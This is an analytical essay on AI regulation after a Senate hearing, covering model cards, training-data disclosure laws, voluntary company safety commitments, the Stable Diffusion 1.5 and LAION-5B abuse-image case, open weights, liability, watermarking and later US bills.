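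Mitchell designed model cards to count as launches at Google, so that doing the thinking a card requires would help team members' careers. But a company that rewards staff for releasing a card may not care whether the card is any good.

### What an average hides

Suppose the developers of the cancer detector test it on 800 men and 200 women who have cancer. It finds 760 of the cases in men and 140 of those in women. That is 90% overall, and a card that gave only this figure would look reassuring. Disaggregated evaluation shows that the detector finds 95% of cancers in men and 70% in women. Women are a fifth of the patients but account for 60 of the 100 missed cancers. The average also depends on who is in the test. With 900 men and 100 women, the same detector would score 92.5%.

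These percentages measure recall, the share of real cases that a system finds. Mitchell also used cancer detection to explain why the choice of measure matters. A detector can raise its recall by flagging more people, including healthy ones, so developers should also report precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. She asked senators not to write "accuracy" into law because it can be badly misleading. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so if 10 people in 1,000 have cancer, a detector that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate.

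Splitting the results makes each figure less certain. With 200 women in the test, the margin of error on the 70% is about six percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap. With 20 women, it would be about 20 points. Developers who divide patients by sex, age and ethnicity at once soon reach groups that small, and may need to collect more data before they can draw conclusions. The results also don't show what causes a gap. The training data may have included too few women, which the dataset card would help an auditor check.

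### What companies must show

Mitchell suggested that regulators specify what companies must show, such as fair performance across groups, but not how to build their systems. At the hearing she gave the example of privacy. She said experts once thought nobody could guarantee it mathematically, but researchers found ways to do so once they had it as a clear goal. She didn't name a method, but the best known is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a system's results. Removing any one person's record then changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5%, so the result reveals very little about whether that person was in the data.

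A rule about methods can backfire. Mitchell said that if a law forbade developers to infer gender, they might be unable to certify that a model does not discriminate by gender. In the cancer example, nobody can compare recall for men and women without knowing each patient's gender.

The privacy example only partly supports her. It shows that researchers can meet a precise goal, but academics developed differential privacy without a regulator demanding it. Mitchell also conceded that her hopes for regulation might be naive. Her proposals cover more than results, because documents proving due diligence are evidence of how a company works.

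A rule about results also depends on the quality of the tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on a standard biology test with four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Models can also do well because the questions were in their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A regulator who asks for results therefore needs to know about the data as well.

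Companies object that their data is a trade secret. Mitchell replied that they could be transparent without publishing it, by showing it to a few trusted people under a non-disclosure agreement, as they show their accounts to financial auditors. She told Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that government staff could work inside companies on these terms and "lift the hood". She also warned lawmakers not to get drawn into arguing about full publication when this option was available.

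Her answer deals with the fear that competitors will learn companies' secrets, but journalists and artists still could not find out whether a company used their work, and the public would have to trust the auditor. The auditor would also need to understand how the systems work. Mitchell acknowledged to Durbin that recruiting people with that knowledge would be difficult when large companies were offering packages worth a million dollars.

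### Disclosure since the hearing

Voluntary documentation was already uneven when Mitchell testified. In 2024, Liang and colleagues surveyed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that most of the heavily downloaded models had one. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often, although Mitchell had invented model cards largely to report limits and test results.

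The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, scores large developers on 100 indicators. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges that part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies, including xAI. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, withheld figures on computing power and energy that it had published a year earlier. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, although it is unclear how much of that came from the new indicators.

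Commercial pressure may lead some companies to disclose more. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosure of data, computing power and other inputs. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about its data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

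Lawmakers have begun to require some of what Mitchell wanted. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights. Under the official template, developers that scrape the web must list the sites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The duty began on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before that date. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

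California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI systems open to the public must publish a high-level description of their datasets, covering the sources, any personal information or copyrighted material, and any use of synthetic data, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* sets out. Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs, according to Hattingh. Both laws differ from Mitchell's plan for confidential audits, which would give a few experts much more information than the laws give the public. A list of websites may help a newspaper discover that a company used its articles, but a researcher could not use it to find which fifth of the examples makes a model misbehave.

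xAI has raised the trade-secret objection even to this much disclosure. It sued California in December 2025, calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief defending the law.

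## Harris's case for binding rules

Mitchell wanted to give companies better reasons to examine their own systems. Harris thought that competition would outweigh those reasons, and that restraint would therefore last only if the law required it of every company.

### Facebook, TikTok and the bear

Harris's main evidence was Facebook's 2018 shift from viral videos towards posts by friends and family, under the slogan "time well spent". He wrote that by 2024 Facebook and Instagram were trying to win back market share from TikTok with Reels, which he described as essentially the same viral videos.

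Mark Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that the change had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. It is harder to show that this caused TikTok's rise. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, spent heavily on advertising, and its app was unusually good at choosing videos by strangers, so it might have grown as fast if Facebook had not made the change. It is also unclear whether the new policy was socially responsible. Documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show that Facebook's own researchers warned that it rewarded angry posts, because those drew more comments.

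The example also concerns something users enjoyed and could find elsewhere. Many AI safety measures don't take away anything users enjoy. Protecting a model's parameters from theft, for example, costs money but doesn't make customers leave.

According to Hendrix, Harris also said that people in at least two of the biggest technology companies compare regulators to a bear chasing the industry. The bear eats the slowest company, so each of the others only has to point to a competitor that is doing worse on trust and safety. If managers think this way, the worst company sets the standard for the rest, and they can all do less when it gets worse. A legal minimum would change this, because a company that fell below it would be breaking the law however badly its competitors behaved.

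### Measuring the promises

Harris told the senators he had seen very little clear progress on the commitments that AI companies made at the White House from July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' progress in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then scored each of the 16 signatories on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

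The average company met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. They appeared to do best on watermarking and provenance, with 92%, but half of them received those points automatically because they made no image or audio models. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the kind of staff whose decline Harris had described.

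These results are better than "very little clear progress" suggests, but they measure disclosure, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, especially about security. Some of the scores are also generous, since Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did other things that worked against it. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. For example, every signatory reported its models' capabilities, which it might have done anyway for marketing.

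Later promises were more detailed. After a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 12 companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies could have promised far more by copying their competitors, since a company that matched the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

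Stelling and colleagues also found something close to the bear story in writing. Several companies measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have already released, which could let standards fall together. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that when one laboratory lowers its standards, the market rewards others for following.

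In February 2026 Anthropic, the highest scorer, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). The newer promise may prove valuable, but Anthropic could withdraw it too. This evidence supports Harris more strongly than the Facebook example does, because it comes from AI companies and concerns the dangers they consider most serious. It doesn't show that laws would work better, and Wang and colleagues noted that there was still little evidence comparing mandatory rules with voluntary ones.

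### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The sharpest exchange between Harris and Mitchell concerned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the AI company Runway released with open weights in October 2022. The model built on work by a German university group and used computing power supplied by Stability AI. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of billions of images that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, had helped fund, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). Thorn is a nonprofit that builds tools against child abuse.

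In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained images of child sexual abuse. Its researchers searched the dataset without looking at the images, mainly by using software that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which child protection organisations confirmed 1,008.

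Harris told the senators that the model had trained on "thousands of images" of abuse. That matches the suspected count but not the confirmed one, and both are counts of images in the dataset, LAION-5B. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) points out that Stable Diffusion trained on only parts of LAION-5B. The number of abuse images it trained on is therefore unknown. The danger doesn't depend on that number alone, because a model trained on adult pornography and innocent pictures of children can combine the two.

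LAION withdrew the dataset at once, but the model remained available. In April 2024, ten companies, including Stability AI and the model-sharing site Civitai, signed principles drawn up by Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, to keep generative AI from producing such material. Harris believed Hugging Face had signed as well. Thorn does not list Hugging Face among the signatories, though the company helped write the accompanying paper.

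That summer Harris and David Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, asked Hugging Face why it still hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5. People had downloaded the model from the site more than 6 million times in the previous month, according to their IEEE Spectrum article, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). A spokesperson said the company did not tolerate abuse material but did not directly answer the question. The day before publication, the two men found the model was gone. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which did not reply. Thorn thinks Runway probably took it down but has no confirmation.

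Three weeks later Harris told the subcommittee that users had since uploaded dozens of copies to Hugging Face and the company had chosen to leave them there. He said he respected Mitchell's research and did not expect her to answer for her employer. Mitchell replied that she had not known and would like to follow up with him. She then said that searching for such material carries legal risk and that attempts to block it may censor legitimate content.

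That is a difficulty for anyone searching a dataset, but Harris was asking for something simpler. He wanted Hugging Face to refuse files called Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it could do without anyone viewing an illegal image. Users could rename the files, but many people who upload copies want others to find them, and a host can also compare a file's digital fingerprint with the original's.

Copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 were still on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The page for one of them, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes it as an archive of the version Runway took down. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported that LAION had republished its dataset in August 2024 with thousands of links removed. Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on it.

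In 2025 404 Media found that users had moved thousands of models designed to imitate real people from Civitai to Hugging Face, some with software that copied them in batches. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of the nine most popular image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in a photograph in response to a plain request, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and French authorities.

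### Open weights and graded access

Harris concluded from this case that no AI law should exempt open models, because a company can never get a model's weights back once it releases them. He warned senators to expect requests for an exemption, because companies had lobbied hard for one from the EU's AI Act and partly succeeded. The act excuses some open general-purpose models from certain documentation duties if they don't pose a systemic risk, but it still requires a summary of their training data.

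Mitchell called openness a gradient. At Hugging Face she had worked on gating, which requires people to give personal details or show a training certificate before they can download a model or dataset. The developer decides how much to require based on the harms it can foresee. Gating could deter casual misuse and record who has downloaded the model. It does little once an approved user shares the file publicly, as the copies of Stable Diffusion show. Gating works better when the developer keeps the weights and lets approved people use the model over the internet, but then the model is not open in Harris's sense.

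There is a good case for open release. Universities and small companies can study and adapt models they could not afford to build, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone else. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet, because it lacked evidence that they added enough risk beyond what closed models and other technology already posed. The Stable Diffusion case also provides an argument for openness, since Stanford's researchers could not have searched LAION-5B if it had been private, like the data behind a closed image generator.

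That argument is stronger for open data than for open weights, and neither requires an exemption from the law. A rule requiring developers to check training images against lists of known abuse material could apply to both open and closed models. But Thorn found that offenders mostly used versions of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists had trained further on adult material, so a careful original developer would have prevented only some of the abuse.

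### Liability, licences and labels

Harris asked Congress to make AI companies liable for their products. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked why existing tort and contract law was not enough. Toner answered that it is unclear how courts should divide responsibility among the companies involved, and that liability for faulty software was a poor precedent. With Stable Diffusion, for example, a university group designed the technology, Runway released the model, Stability AI paid for computing, LAION compiled the data, Hugging Face hosted the result and strangers misused it. A liability law has to specify which of them a victim can sue. Such a law would also address the problem in the bear story, because each company would pay for the harm it causes and gain nothing by pointing to a worse company.

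Licensing would take effect before any harm occurred. Harris compared it to law and medicine, where people who break their profession's code can lose the right to practise. His suggested code said that systems should not hurt people, discriminate or give harmful false advice. No chatbot would meet that code if it were read literally, so regulators would need to decide how much error is acceptable and how to test for it. Licences could also protect the largest companies from competitors who cannot afford the process. Harris told Blumenthal that a state could hardly run such a system, partly because of the cost, and this was one reason he wanted Congress to do it.

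His other central request was for provenance data that is hard to remove. He described several forms to Kennedy. A company can tell people they are talking to a machine, or put a visible mark on an image, but anyone can crop that mark out. It can also hide a pattern in the pixels that software can detect, or store a fingerprint of each image in a database to identify copies later. Harris said Google DeepMind's hidden watermark, SynthID, looked good, though he had not tested it.

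Provenance rules work poorly for open-weight models, because people who run a model themselves can often turn off the watermark. In Stable Diffusion's original code, they could do this by deleting one line. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a picture is real. California still adopted much of Harris's idea two days after the hearing, in its AI Transparency Act. The act requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technology allows. Lawmakers later set the act's starting date as August 2, 2026, and barred hosting sites from knowingly offering systems that don't add such disclosures, beginning in 2027.

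### "Shall" and "may"

Harris said that lobbyists in California, sometimes working through industry groups, persuaded legislators at the last minute to replace "shall", which creates a duty, with "may", which only gives permission, making bills meaningless. He said legislators also told civil society groups like his own that a bold bill would fail unless they weakened it, sometimes in several rounds. Harris was describing his opponents, and his account cannot be checked because he named no bill, company or lobbyist. It does fit the late amendments that narrowed whistleblower protection in California's SB 53.

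SB 53 also shows that companies can use permissive language even under a binding law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for violating it. But most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes those commitments hard to break.

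Harris attached quotations from ten chief executives to show that the industry itself wanted regulation. Some of the quotations are clear. Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, for example, called AI "too important not to regulate". Others commit the speaker to almost nothing. Zuckerberg said that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards", and IBM's Arvind Krishna favoured rules with a light touch. Harris joked that the lobbyists must not be talking to their bosses. In his written statement he gave a simpler explanation, that executives may want regulation in general while opposing most of the specific rules proposed.

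Blumenthal asked all four witnesses whether regulation would slow innovation or help China. Toner conceded that badly designed rules can hold back innovation, but said companies use China as an all-purpose excuse. She pointed out that China regulates its AI industry heavily and had trouble getting advanced chips. She also recalled that when American rules made banks pay for credit card fraud, the banks invented better security. Saunders thought a disaster would hurt AI more than regulation would, as Chernobyl had hurt nuclear power, and that a lead over China was worth little if China could steal the models. Harris argued that clear federal rules would cost companies less than lawsuits under old laws and a different statute in every state.

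These replies work best against the claim that any regulation is harmful. They are less useful for judging the cost of a particular rule, and licensing every high-risk system would cost far more than labelling images. Open weights are an even harder case, because an American law cannot stop a Chinese company such as DeepSeek from publishing a model, although it could bind the American sites that host it.

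### California's election deepfake laws

Harris offered two California bills, which he had helped write, as a model for Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the day of the hearing. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label certain deceptive AI-made election content when users reported it. AB 2839 let candidates, election officials and others sue people who distributed such content, and it required makers of parody to label their work.

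Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Vice President Kamala Harris, sued immediately. On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839. He accepted that deepfakes could endanger elections but found that the law restricted too much speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the state had less restrictive options, such as answering falsehoods with facts. The required label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025.

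Mendez struck down AB 2655 the same month for a different reason. X and the video site Rumble had joined the challenge, and he ruled that the bill conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability. He therefore did not need to decide whether it also violated free speech.

Congress could amend Section 230 to allow a federal version, but it cannot legislate around the First Amendment. A national law that copied AB 2839 would probably face a First Amendment objection too, while a narrow duty to label paid political advertisements, which Harris also supported, would be easier to defend. Congress has had more success with sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. It does not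 regulate the AI models that produce such images.

### Congress after the hearing

The White House moved away from binding rules in January 2025, when President Trump signed an order replacing the previous administration's approach to AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says this reduced outside constraint on the laboratories. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws it considered too burdensome. Harris had argued for federal regulation by citing the prospect of 50 different state laws, which opponents of regulation used to argue for stopping the states.

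Blumenthal and Hawley split the ideas in their framework among narrower bills. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. In the same week, Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which comes closest to Harris's request on liability. It would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable, for instance if it substantially changed the system. Neither bill had become law by December 2026.

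By then members of Congress had made three more proposals for frontier AI, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
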